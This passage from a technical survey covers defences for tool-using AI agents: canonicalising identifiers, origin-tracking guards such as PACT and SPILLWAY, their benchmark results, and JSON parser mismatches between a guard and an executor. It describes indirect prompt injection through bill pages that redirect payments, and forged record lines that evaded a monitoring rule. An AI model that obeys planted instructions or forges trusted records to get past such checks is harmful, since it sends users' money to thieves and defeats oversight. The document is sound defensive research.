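which for 599 pairs is about 0.6%. To show in this way that false merges affect fewer than one pair in 10,000, a tester would need about 38,000 pairs without an error. The figure also holds only for pairs like those in the test. Thieves choose their look-alike addresses, so a low rate on random pairs says little about them.

These tests cover only the canonicaliser, so they would miss a program that calls it too late. A further test should send both members of each matching pair through the whole guard and check that the decisions agree. If the guard accepts x but rejects n(x), some check probably runs before the conversion. For Auth.js, this test would have needed an address with an unusual @ sign. Such characters are easy to find by searching Unicode for everything that NFKC converts to ASCII punctuation.

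The suite should run again after every upgrade of the programming language or a library, and compare the new outputs with stored ones, because a new version may be idempotent and still canonicalise old values differently.

### Language models as canonicalisers

A language model told to "rewrite this value in its standard form" is a less reliable substitute for these rules, because it converts each spelling separately and nothing ensures that it produces the same form both times. Suppose a model writes a quantity as digits with probability 0.9 and as words otherwise, whatever the input. Two spellings of the same quantity then receive the same form with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For a record with three such fields, the chance that all three match is only about 55%.

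*ETC-Bench* (Qian, Du and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often models are consistent in this way. The benchmark has 1,098 pairs of sentences in 12 languages. Each pair gives two ways of writing down the same speech, such as "The recipe calls for 2 eggs" and "The recipe calls for two eggs". A model canonicalises each sentence in a separate session and scores a point only if the outputs are identical and still close in meaning to the inputs.

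Three models scored 3.5%, 4.6% and 13.9% when they had no explicit rules for the canonical forms. With written rules for each kind of variation, such as "quantity in ASCII digits", the same models scored 43.3%, 43.8% and 68.8%. Even with the rules, the best model failed on nearly a third of the pairs and about a quarter of the numeric expressions.

These scores don't transfer directly to account numbers and amounts. Some of the benchmark's pairs are harder than any a payment filter needs to match, and others it must treat as different. For example, the benchmark treats Sara and Sarah as equivalent because they sound alike, but a bank may have customers with each name. The models did better than the study's conventional rule-based programs, which averaged between 3.7% and 9.4%, mainly because those programs cover few of the variations in the benchmark.

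A canonicaliser must preserve meaning, because a program can also make outputs identical by destroying information. Qian and colleagues found 81 pairs in Bengali and Hindi that one rule-based program made identical by deleting marks that carry meaning. Their test of meaning rejected all 81, but it depends on a similarity score with a tolerance, and a slightly looser tolerance would have accepted 31% of them. For identifiers, a list of pairs that must not match is a more reliable test.

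A language model is better suited to finding values than to converting them. It can recognise an account number in a long email and copy it out, and ordinary code can then canonicalise the string and check the remainder. The code always converts every spelling of the account number to the same form, and the guard can confirm that the copied string occurs in the email. SkillGuard similarly uses a model to decide which values in a document matter and fixed rules to compare them.

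## Tracing a value back to its origin in tool-using agents

An assistant that reads web pages and emails for a user may follow instructions their writers have put in them, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, a page about a bill might state that the payee has changed banks, and the assistant would then use the user's authority to pay a thief. Filters cannot recognise every such sentence, so many guards check where the values in a tool call came from. Such a guard can accept an account number from the user's address book even if the assistant has just read a malicious page, and refuse one from a web page even if the page looks harmless.

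The check has to examine each argument separately. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to supply the body of the email but must not supply the recipient. Suppose the body comes from the page in two calls, but the recipient comes from the user in one and from the page in the other. A guard that checks only whether a call contains anything from the web treats both calls the same way, so it either blocks the harmless email or sends the dangerous one.

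### An index of origins

A guard can keep an origin index, a table of the values the assistant has received and the sources that supplied them. It builds and uses the index in six steps:

1. When text arrives, such as the user's message or a tool's result, the guard notes the source and how far it trusts that source.
2. It picks out the values in the text. Typed fields already separate them, while free text needs a search for patterns, such as two letters followed by two digits for an IBAN.
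3. It converts each value to the canonical form for its type. The type and the canonical form together are the key.
4. It adds the source to the set stored under that key, without removing any earlier source.
5. When the assistant proposes a tool call, the guard converts each argument in the same way and looks it up.
6. If the index has no entry for an argument, the guard treats the value as untrusted.

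Suppose the user's address book holds one account, SWIFT's British sample, and the assistant has read the page with the bill. The index then contains these entries:

| Type | Canonical form | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| IBAN | GB29NWBK60161331926819 | Address book |
| IBAN | GB82WEST12345698765432 | Web page |
| Amount | GBP [0, 125, 1] | Web page |

Because the type is part of the key, the phrase "1,250 customers" on the page would not match a payment of 1250 pounds.

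Step 6 is necessary because the page could have influenced anything the assistant wrote after reading it. An unmatched value may be a sum the assistant calculated or a spelling the canonicaliser does not cover. Many unmatched values are correct, though, so the guard should be this strict only with arguments that can do damage, such as the payee.

Sometimes the assistant builds an argument from several sources. For example, a payment reference might join the user's name to an invoice number from the page. Either source could have shaped the result, so the guard should record both and give the reference the lower of their two trust levels.

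Sometimes the same complete value comes from two sources, for example when the user types an account number that also appears on a page the assistant reads. If the assistant applied the lower of the two trust levels, it would refuse a payee the user had named, and anyone could block a payment by publishing the account number on such a page. For an account number, the user's mention should be enough to give the value the user's trust level, since such long values almost never match by chance. For an amount like 1250, the match in the user's text may be a coincidence, so the lower level is safer.

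### The payment with and without canonical forms

The effect of canonical forms depends on how the guard treats unmatched values. The table shows two situations, one where only the web page contains the specimen account and one where the user typed it into the request with spaces. The call contains the compact spelling in both.

| Who supplied the account | Treatment of unmatched values | Result when comparing raw text | Result when comparing canonical forms |
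|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Allow | Pays the account | Refuses |
| Web page | Refuse | Refuses, with no known source | Refuses and names the page |
| User | Allow | Pays the account | Pays the account |
| User | Refuse | Refuses wrongly | Pays the account |

A guard that allows unmatched values needs the canonical form to protect the money. A guard that refuses them keeps the money safe without it, but the canonical form prevents the wrong refusal in the last row. It also lets the guard tell the user "this account appears only on the web page you asked me to read", which is easier to act on than "unknown account".

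The user asked the assistant to pay the bill, and the page may be the only place that gives the account number, so the guard should show the user the full number and ask them to confirm it. If the user confirms, the guard adds the confirmation to the index as a new source for that account. The page can reasonably supply the amount, since the user asked to pay whatever amount is on the bill, but an upper limit is still sensible.

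### PACT: a trust requirement for each argument

Fan and colleagues built a guard called PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), which is distinct from the similarly named PACE. Each tool has a contract that gives every argument a role, and the role determines which sources may supply the value. PACT ranks sources in four levels, from most to least trusted: trusted constants from the agent's own software, the user, structured results from internal tools, and external material such as web pages, emails and files.

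| Role | Typical arguments | Least trusted source allowed by default |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, account, web address, file path | User |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | User or trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access token | Trusted constant |
| Content | Message body, summary | External material |
| Selector | Search handle, filter | Depends on the tool |
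| Control | Option to overwrite a file | A cautious default |

Each value carries a set of origins O and a trust level t. When the assistant combines two values, PACT merges their tags by the rule

merge((O₁, t₁), (O₂, t₂)) = (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

In PACT, ordinary processing never removes an origin from a value's tag or raises the value's trust level. The tag also lists any unmet conditions, which merge in the same way as origins. Before a call runs, PACT checks that each argument's trust level is high enough for its role and that none of its origins is forbidden for that role.

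A value's origins matter as well as its trust level. If an internal tool summarises a web page, the summary may have the higher trust level of a tool result, but its origins still include the page. In a controlled test, PACT stopped 100% of attacks, but only 80% when Fan and colleagues switched off the tracking of origins across steps.

All this assumes that the guard knows the origins, but a language model writes its tool calls as plain text without tags. PACT therefore has a resolver, which works through these rules and stops at the first that applies:

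1. If the argument exactly matches something from the user or a trusted constant, it gets that source's tag.
2. If it exactly matches a field or an object identifier in an earlier tool result, it gets that field's tag.
3. If it is clearly a transformation of known values, it gets their merged tags.
4. If the origin is unclear and the role carries authority, as a payee does, it gets a low trust level.
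5. Otherwise a language model classifies it, and PACT assigns a cautious label if the model's confidence is low.

A canonicaliser would let the first two rules catch more values. If the comparison is literal, an account number the user typed with spaces doesn't match the same number without them, and PACT refuses a payee the user chose unless the third rule recognises the change. Because of the order of the rules, a value found both in the user's text and on a web page counts as the user's, which is reasonable for account numbers but risky for amounts.

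On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic pipeline assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right origin to 77.4%. If the origin errors were independent, a payment would have the right origin for both its account and its amount only about 60% of the time. Many errors only cause refusals, but Fan and colleagues consider assigning too high a trust level to tool output the most important remaining failure. Systematic role errors are also worse than random ones. PACT stopped 88% of attacks when half of the roles were wrong at random, but only 40% when every target was mislabeled as content.

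Fan and colleagues also tested PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant works with simulated bank accounts, email, chat and travel bookings, and some tool results contain planted instructions. They used 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, PACT | Attacks stopped, no defence | Attacks stopped, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 18.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
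| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 45.4% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

The paper's prose gives 96.3% instead of 100% for PACT on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. The difference is a single attack, since each of the 27 counts for 3.7 points. Even without a defence, the models resisted between 24 and 26 of the attacks, so PACT had at most three left to block. With no successful attacks in 27 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate extends to about 12%. The loss of completed tasks is better established, because it was measured on 97 tasks and appears with all five models.

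### SPILLWAY: trusting typed fields

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) checks only where an action goes, such as the recipient of an email or a payment. The guard relies on tools returning data in typed fields. An email's sender arrives in a field declared as the sender, while injected instructions usually arrive in free text such as the body. An attacker who can write only free text cannot put an account into a typed field.

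SPILLWAY first asks whether the assistant learned a target from a tool and not from the user. Let T be the text of the user's request, after some normalisation of spelling, and U the text of all tool output. From each value, the guard takes the email and web addresses it contains, and the whole value if it has at least four characters. The value is "taint-novel" if at least one of these pieces, t, satisfies

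t ∈ U and t ∉ T.

The guard compares identity values after folding their case and collapsing whitespace. A taint-novel target may be legitimate, since a user who asks for a reply to an email rarely types the sender's address. SPILLWAY accepts such a target if it appears in an index of typed fields and nowhere in free text.

The index holds values whose declared type is an identity, such as an email address or a host name, and values from fields for senders, recipients, participants or channels. Only tools that read data can add to the index, so the assistant cannot make an address trusted by writing it somewhere and reading it back. A read adds nothing if its arguments are taint-novel.

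SPILLWAY also requires whole-value grounding: the complete target must occur in the user's request or in the results of tools that actually ran. A short identifier needs stronger evidence, either from the user or from a typed field of the same kind, because short numbers can match by chance.

The specimen account shows why grounding matters. Collapsing whitespace keeps the gaps in the printed number, so the compact number in the call does not occur on the page. It is not in the user's request either. It is therefore not taint-novel as defined above, and a guard that checked only taint-novel values would allow the payment. The grounding rule should reject the compact number because it occurs nowhere. But if that rule used a looser comparison than the taint-novelty test, it could find the account on the page and let it through, so both tests need the same canonical form.

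Strict rules like these refuse some legitimate calls, so SPILLWAY lets a local language model reconsider certain refusals. A separate set of fixed rules, the sanitiser, removes text that looks like an instruction before the assistant reads it, and the judging model may never approve a target that appears in the removed text. In one test without the sanitiser, the user asked the assistant to "pay the bill", which does not identify the payee, and the judging model approved a transfer to the attacker's account. One sanitiser rule removes claims that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account, so it would presumably also remove a genuine notice from a supplier that has moved banks.

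Lim and colleagues ran SPILLWAY on the four AgentDojo suites with three models, for a total of 12 combinations of suite and model and 2,847 attacked tasks. They compared it with four other defences. The figures are means over the 12 combinations.

| Defence | How it decides | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's task hidden | 31.4% | 9.4% |
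| Progent | Applies a policy that a language model wrote | 37.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | Checks each call against a plan | 45.3% | 1.6% |
| ROPE | Lets a model choose the sources a task may use | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| SPILLWAY | Looks targets up in the user's text and typed fields | 47.4% | 0% |

Without attacks, SPILLWAY completed 52.2% of the tasks and the undefended agent completed 54.0%. Under attack, SPILLWAY completed more tasks than the undefended agent because its sanitiser removed text that would have distracted the model. Part of this advantage is due to the benchmark, since one sanitiser rule matches its attack template. On the smallest model, at least, SPILLWAY did not need the sanitiser to stop every attack, because the target check alone also did so.

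Other attacks succeeded slightly more often. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 0.6% of cases on average. About two of the 144 attacks that the developers had not used when writing their rules succeeded.

Lim and colleagues say that SPILLWAY's guarantee does not cover malicious content sent to a legitimate recipient, false statements in the assistant's answer, or information leaked through a later call to an accepted target. The guarantee also assumes that no tool provider puts an attacker's values into identity fields. The scoring leaves out attacks whose target the user had already named and attacks that only change what a text says. Leaving these out did not change SPILLWAY's count of successful attacks, which was already zero, but it removed all the counted successes from three of ROPE's cells.

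Typed fields are vulnerable because outsiders can fill some of them. Anyone who sends an email controls the sender field, so the attacker's address can enter SPILLWAY's index. Lim and colleagues tested this with 126 attacked tasks, but only one attack succeeded against the undefended agent. With the sanitiser off, SPILLWAY refused that one because the address also appeared in free text. With the sanitiser on, the assistant never proposed the email. One case is little evidence of how safe sender fields are.

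### Carrying labels instead of matching

PACT's resolver and SPILLWAY work out a value's origin after the assistant has written the tool call. Taint tracking instead labels data when it arrives and passes the label to everything derived from it. In an ordinary program, this makes canonical forms unnecessary for finding the origin. If a function removes the spaces from an account number, the result keeps the input's label.

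Language models interrupt this process because they read the request and the page as one text and write new text, with no record of which input produced which output. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and others, works around this by having a planning model write a program while a separate, isolated step handles the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the data through it. In the payment example, the program could read the account from the page and then pay it, and the interpreter would record that the account came from the page. FIDES, another 2025 system, attaches labels to data, updates them as the agent works, and checks them against policies before calls run.

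| | Matching afterwards | Carrying labels |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the agent | A check before each call | A runtime that tracks data, and for CaMeL a new planner |
| Value in a new spelling | Found if the canonicaliser covers the spelling | Label stays attached |
| Paraphrased or encoded value | Usually no match | Label stays attached if the runtime did the conversion |
| Chance match with a trusted value | Can give the wrong origin | No effect |

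The main drawback of labels is that agents can complete fewer tasks. In Fan and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 11% to 31% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL on the three models for which the paper's claims of perfect security for PACT are consistent. FIDES completed 20% to 60%, about as many as an agent with no defence, but it did not stop more attacks than that agent on any model.

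Fan and colleagues attribute these results to the two systems judging a whole call at once. In a separate test with 17 small scenarios, where the guards received correct origins, CaMeL refused six of nine harmless calls, FIDES refused three, and PACT refused none. But Fan and colleagues wrote these versions of CaMeL and FIDES themselves, to compare the principles rather than the complete systems. A guard that uses labels doesn't have to judge whole calls, and PACT's rules would work equally well with labels carried by a runtime.

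Matching takes little compute. PACT completed 99% of its checks in under 272 microseconds, and in a week-long trial with 15 tools, preparing the contracts took 75 minutes. In that trial PACT stopped all 13 attacks and refused none of the 267 harmless calls. SPILLWAY added less than one model call and less than half a second per task in its timing tests, whereas MELON, Progent and DRIFT added between 2.2 and 13.6 model calls. The main drawback of matching is error. PACT, for example, assigned the wrong origin to more than a fifth of the arguments.

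### Judges and values they cannot find

PACT and SPILLWAY both hand some of the unclear cases to a language model. Ma and colleagues tested seven models on this task and found that they often reject a correct value when the text they see doesn't state it. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark with long tool results, the judges' acceptance rate was 23 to 36 percentage points lower for correct values missing from the visible conversation than for those present in it. The missing values include reformatted values, inferred values and values from text that the program had cut, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reformatting alone.

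Ma and colleagues found a more serious weakness in a controlled test. They gave the judges a list of eight entries, one of them correct, and changed only the order. In one version the correct entry was visible to the judge. In the other it came last, where the program cut it off, while a wrong entry stayed visible. The four judges scored the correct value above a wrong one between 92% and nearly 100% of the time when the correct entry was visible, but only 40% to 49% of the time when it was not. Guessing would give 50%. The judges tended to choose the visible value.

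Showing a judge where a value occurs can make it more likely to accept a wrong one. For 59 wrong values, Ma and colleagues added the passages from the assistant's history in which each one appeared. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, and the fourth, the largest model, accepted two. An origin index would supply the same kind of passage, so a guard should tell the judge how trusted the source is as well as where the value occurred.

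Ma and colleagues' remedy, DeRef, has a second model read the full history without seeing the proposed value and write down what the value should be. With this reference, the judges ranked the correct value higher at least 98% of the time in the test with the hidden entry. The judges also followed wrong references. When the researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks.

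This kind of reference would not show whether the account in the payment example is the right one. If asked which account the bill should be paid to, the second model would take the number from the web page, and the judge would find that the call matches the second model's answer. Ma and colleagues warn that a tool result written to mislead the second model could make a judge accept a wrong argument.

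### Forged origins

An attacker can also imitate a source that the guard trusts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o. Their rule for bank transfers raised an alarm unless the payee had already appeared in the text as the recipient or sender of a transaction. Compared with an alarm on every transfer, the rule cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell from 79% to 70%.

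The researchers then took each run that had raised an alarm and added one line that was laid out like an account record and named the attacker's payee. The alarm disappeared in 94% of the 403 banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of 203 runs. The rules recognised a trusted record by its layout, and anyone who can write text that the assistant reads can copy that layout.

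Naming the payee in an ordinary sentence or another spelling removed no alarms, because the rule did not recognise such lines as records. This gave no real protection, since a canonicaliser that covered more spellings would have made the rule accept some of those forgeries. When a lookup allows an action on a match, covering more spellings helps the forger as well as the user, unless the guard also checks where the record came from.

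Kekatos and colleagues repaired the rule by counting a payee as known only if it came in the answer to a lookup that the assistant itself had issued. After this change, none of the planted lines removed an alarm, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The weak and repaired rules gave identical results on runs without planted lines, so a test suite for an origin index needs forged records as well as ordinary ones. The repair does not help if an attacker can forge the lookup or control the tool that answers it.

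Genuine records can also contain values that an attacker chose, as in address poisoning on Ethereum. A similar trick could work against a rule that trusts every past sender. The record would be real, and it would arrive in answer to a real lookup. The index should therefore record who could have written a value as well as where it appeared:

| Where the value appeared | Who could have put it there |
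|---|---|
| The user's message | The user, or the author of any text the user pasted |
| The address book | The user, and any program that may add contacts |
| Recipient of a past payment | Whoever approved that payment |
| Sender of a past payment | Anyone who can send money to the account |
| A web page or the body of an email | Its author, and sometimes other people who can post there |

Kekatos and colleagues also propose that a trusted contact should predate the current session, that an approval should cover the exact payee and amount, and that a new payee should need explicit confirmation. They could not test these conditions because the recorded runs lack the necessary information. Each AgentDojo run contains only one message from the user, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. In recorded customer-service conversations from τ-bench, another benchmark, the user gave permission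 before the assistant changed anything in 52.5% of cases.

Approvals also need a canonical form. If the user confirms GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 and 1,250.00 pounds, the guard should store the approval under GB82WEST12345698765432 and GBP [0, 125, 1], and accept only a call whose arguments reduce to the same pair.

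## When the guard and the executor read the same data differently

An approval stored under GB82WEST12345698765432 and GBP [0, 125, 1] protects the user only if the executor, the component that carries out the payment, reads the same account and amount from the call as the guard did. The executor is usually a separate program, often written in another language and maintained by another team. If it interprets the call by different rules, it can pay a different sum even though the guard's canonicaliser made no mistake.

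Units are the simplest case. Suppose the call contains the amount 125000, and the guard's declaration for the field gives the unit as pence. The guard correctly converts this to 1,250 pounds and approves it. If the payment program expects pounds, it pays 125,000 pounds. Missing fields cause similar mismatches. When a call doesn't name a currency, the guard may assume pounds while the executor fills in euros.

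### What JSON leaves open

Two programs can also disagree about which values a call contains. Tool calls usually travel as JSON, in which an object is a list of names with their values. The current specification, Bray (2017), *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259), recommends but does not require that the names in an object be unique, so an object that contains the same name twice is still legal JSON. According to Bray, software handles such objects unpredictably. Many programs keep only the last copy, some report an error, and some return every copy.

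In JavaScript, a later copy of a name always overwrites an earlier one, a rule quoted in the blog post *JSON Lesson* (2013). Douglas Crockford, who wrote the first JSON specification, would have preferred to make unique names compulsory but thought this impossible. In the mailing-list post *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013) suggested that parsers should either reject duplicates or keep only the last copy. RFC 8259 adopted neither rule. In October 2025 a reader complained that its wording contradicts the parallel standard from Ecma, the body that also standardises JavaScript, but RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) lists the complaint as rejected a day later.

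The following order for a shirt is legal JSON:

`{"colour": "red", "colour": "blue", "Size": "M", "copies": "3", "order": 9007199254740993}`

The table shows what two programs could obtain from it. Both programs are invented, but real parsers differ in each of these ways.

| Part of the object | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours | red, because it keeps the first copy | blue, because it keeps the last copy |
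| "Size", where the program expects "size" | No size, because it matches names exactly | M, because it ignores case |
| Number of copies, sent as text | The text "3" | The number 3 |
| Order number above 2⁵³ | 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740992, because it stores numbers as doubles |

Duplicate fields can appear by accident, for example when a program corrects a field by adding a new copy after the old one. If a bill's amount changes from 1,350 to 1,250 pounds this way, a guard that keeps the last copy approves 1,250 and an executor that keeps the first pays 1,350.

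RFC 8259 allows each program to set its own limits on the size and precision of numbers, so one program may keep the last digit of a large integer while another loses it.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, gave identical tool-call data to 17 parsers and validators and found that most pairs disagreed on some inputs.

Two calls can differ in their raw text and still mean the same thing, because JSON also has several spellings for one string. Any character may appear as an escape, a backslash code that stands for it. Bray's example is `"a\\b"` and `"a\u005Cb"`, which both mean the letter a, a backslash and the letter b. Programs agree on whether two strings are equal if they decode the escapes before comparing the characters. A guard that searches undecoded text will miss some variants.

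### The flaw in the MCP Go SDK

In February 2026, the developers of the official Go software development kit (SDK) for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) disclosed a flaw that causes this kind of disagreement. MCP is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, and the SDK is a library for building programs in the Go language that use it. GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) describes the flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2026-27896.

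MCP messages use the JSON-RPC 2.0 format, which defines exact field names. The SDK parsed them with Go's standard decoder, which ignores letter case when it matches the names in a message to the fields a program expects, so "Method" or "METHOD" counted as "method". The decoder also accepted the long s (ſ) for s and the Kelvin sign for k, as Unicode case folding does. Case folding is useful for text search but wrong for a protocol whose field names have one spelling.

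According to the advisory, a proxy or policy filter that matched exact field names might have missed a message that the SDK then accepted. The official SDKs for TypeScript and Python match case exactly and would have rejected the same message. MITRE's record under the same title (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 7.0 (high), based entirely on possible effects on connected systems, and lists no impact on the SDK itself. MITRE classes the flaw partly as an "interpretation conflict", and an assessment on the day of publication noted no exploitation.

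Version 1.3.1 replaced Go's decoder with a case-sensitive one from another library. As a workaround, Red Hat, which ships the SDK in several products, suggested in the same record that filters could refuse any message whose field names had the wrong case. This is a good rule for a filter regardless, because it removes the ambiguous messages whichever parser comes next.

GitHub Advisory Database's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026), published three weeks after the first advisory, explains that the replacement decoder treated a field name ending in an invisible null character as the plain name. If a message contained both names, the decoder used whichever came last. Filters that compared names exactly could therefore again read a message differently from the SDK, and the developers fixed this in version 1.4.1. This second flaw scored 8.2, higher than the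 first.

Go's developers were already moving towards stricter parsing before these advisories. The Go Blog's *A new experimental Go API for JSON* (2025) argues that an object with duplicate names has no universally agreed meaning, that attackers have exploited this before, and that a decoder should reject such objects by default. Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* confirms that the new package rejects them, while the old one still permits them. The new package also matches case exactly, and a comment in Go's source code calls the old behaviour "a surprising default". Programmers can turn case-insensitive matching back on, but it is then looser than in the old package because it also ignores dashes and underscores.

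For some years, two programs in the same language may read the same message differently. A guard built with the new package would normally ignore a field called "Amount" as unknown, while an executor built with the old package would treat it as "amount".

### Parsing the call once

Repairing parsers one at a time leaves every other pair as it was. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz propose removing the second interpretation altogether. Their design relies on the approved schema, the list of fields that the operator accepted when installing the tool. It works as follows:

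1. One program parses the original bytes. If the schema marks an argument as containing JSON text of its own, the program parses that text too.
2. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema, at every level of the object, and fills in the schema's default values.
3. The guard checks the resulting object.
4. The executor runs that same object and never sees the original bytes.

In the payment example, the program would produce an object with an account, an amount and a currency. It would drop a second amount or an unexpected field before the guard checked the object, so the guard could not approve one payment while the executor made another. Filling in the currency at step 2 also prevents the guard and the executor from assuming different defaults.

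Step 4 is easy when the guard and the executor are parts of one program, because the guard can pass the object directly to the executor. If they run separately, the guard must send the object over the network as bytes, which the executor then parses. This is safe only if the bytes can be parsed in just one way. The guard should therefore write the object in a canonical form, in which each name appears once, there are no unnecessary escapes, and every program parses the numbers to the same values.

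The guard should also seal the bytes, together with the call's identifying number, using a secret key it shares with the executor. The seal is a short code computed from the data and the key, so a program without the key can't change the data and produce a matching code. The executor checks the seal before it parses anything. The seal doesn't stop someone who has the key, and it stops an exact repeat of a recent call only if the executor remembers which calls it has already run.

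In tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, the design stopped all 7,412 inputs built to make a guard and an executor disagree, and it blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls written by six commercial language models. Some inputs got through when the researchers left out the removal of extra fields, the parsing of embedded JSON or the seal, so the design needs all three.

The 7,412 inputs are combinations of changes the researchers already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of disagreement nobody has found yet. Their prototype also doesn't check the types of values, ignores the parts of a schema that offer alternatives, and parses embedded JSON only where the schema marks it. None of the schemas they examined had such a mark, so an operator would have to add it.

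The problem remains if the guard parses the call, approves it and forwards the original bytes, because the executor parses those bytes again by its own rules. Asking the user to approve the call is not enough alone either, because the approval window shows the call as one program parsed it, and the executor may parse it differently. The window should display the object that the executor will receive.

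Removing unapproved fields can stop a tool from working. If its developers add a required field, the tool will reject every call until the operator approves the new schema. These rejections are a nuisance, but they are easier to notice than a payment that differs from its approval.

Even if the data is parsed only once and both programs use the identical object, they can interpret a number in it differently. If the schema calls a field "amount" without giving a unit, one program may treat the value as pounds and the other as pence. The unit belongs in the schema or in a separate field of the object.

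### Canonical bytes for signatures

Because a digital signature fails if a single byte changes, it is as sensitive to spelling as a filter that compares raw text. Here are two spellings of one object:

`{"amount": "1250.00", "account": "GB82WEST12345698765432"}`

`{"account":"GB82WEST12345698765432","amount":"1250.00"}`

If the guard signs one encoding of a payment message and a gateway parses it and writes out another, the signature check fails although the payment is unchanged. The check has failed to recognize a variant of the whole message, just as a filter can miss a variant of a single value. This blocks a legitimate payment, and an operator who sees many such failures may be tempted to switch the check off.

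One remedy is to keep the bytes from changing. JSON Web Signature, an older standard, turns the data into base64 text before signing. Programs normally leave such text alone, but people can't read it in a log. Another remedy is JCS, the canonical form for JSON, which writes both of the objects above in the second spelling. Rundgren and colleagues designed it so that data can travel in its original form while each end computes the signature from a canonical copy.

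A scheme like this works only if every implementation produces identical bytes, with the fields in the same order. JCS sorts field names by their UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit numbers that JavaScript and Java use to store text. It also sorts the fields of nested objects, but keeps lists in their original order. In a test from Rundgren and colleagues, one name is a grinning-face emoji and another is the Hebrew letter dalet with a dot. The emoji comes first because its first code unit is D83D, which is lower than the Hebrew letter's only unit, FB33. A program that sorted by Unicode character numbers would compare 1F600 with FB33 and put the emoji after the Hebrew letter. Other implementations would then reject its signatures. Rundgren and colleagues note that field names rarely contain anything but ASCII, for which both orders agree.

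Numbers are more likely to cause trouble. According to a comment in the code of agent-pay, a small payment package, one JCS library keeps all the digits of a large integer, while the reference version treats every number as a double. The difference does not affect agent-pay, because its prices and other large numbers are already text.

JCS leaves the content of strings unchanged, so a payee's name with Ç as one character gets a different signature from the same name with C and a separate cedilla. Any normalising has to happen before signing, and no later program may normalise again under different rules. JCS also rejects some input, including duplicate property names and broken Unicode, because no canonical form could represent it safely.

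Rundgren and colleagues require a receiver to parse the data and confirm that it follows these restrictions, then check that it is correct for its purpose, then verify the signature, stopping if any step fails. Parsing comes first because the receiver needs the parsed data to compute the canonical copy. The parse-once design avoids parsing before verification because the guard sends the canonical bytes in the sealed call, so the executor can check the seal on the bytes it receives.

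### Signed records and logs

The same need arises when an agent stores information. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that signs each entry in an agent's long-term memory. Each entry records who wrote it, how far to trust it and which earlier entries it came from. The signature covers every other field in the entry.

MemLineage writes entries in CBOR, a binary format for the same kinds of data as JSON. Ordinary CBOR can also encode the same data in several ways. The integer 10 normally takes one byte, 0A, but a longer form, 18 0A, means the same number. The fields of a record can come in any order, and a list can either state its length at the start or end with a stop marker. Canonical CBOR allows only one form in each case, so two programs that encode the same record produce the same bytes. Without it, a signature made by one program could fail verification in another,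 or one record could be mistaken for two.

Ouyang and Hou also want to prevent false merges, in which two different entries share one signature. This can happen if a program signs a reference and an amount by joining their digits. Reference 12 with amount 50 and reference 125 with amount 0 both become 1250, so a signature for one is valid for the other. CBOR marks the type and length of each item, so the two entries are encoded differently. MemLineage's decoder also checks the lengths and types in a record before it verifies the signature.

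Each signed entry then adds a hash to an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a marker with the reason and leaves the original hash in place, so nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. Each hash depends on the entry's signature, and therefore on the canonical bytes.

A guard's log benefits from the same encoding. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend recording what the executor received alongside the call the guard approved. If the log contains only the guard's version, a reviewer will see an approved payment of 1,250 pounds, whatever amount the executor paid. If both versions are in canonical form, comparing their bytes is enough to find any call that the two programs read differently, although the payment may already have left the account.

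## Encodings and transformations that no canonical form covers

Comparing canonical forms matches two spellings of a value only if the canonicaliser has a rule for the way they differ. Its author can write rules for spaces, letter case and number formats because these variations are common and mostly documented. But a program or a language model can also change a value in a way no rule covers, for example by reversing its characters or describing it in other words, and the filter then misses it.

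### Why the rules never cover everything

Adding a rule for each encoding that turns up can still leave gaps. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports tests of an input scanner for AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents. The scanner caught look-alike letters, invisible characters and full-width letters. It missed Base64 and percent-encoded text, which would need extra decoding steps, and caught only some identifiers split across several fields. The tests did not cover text with more than one layer of encoding.

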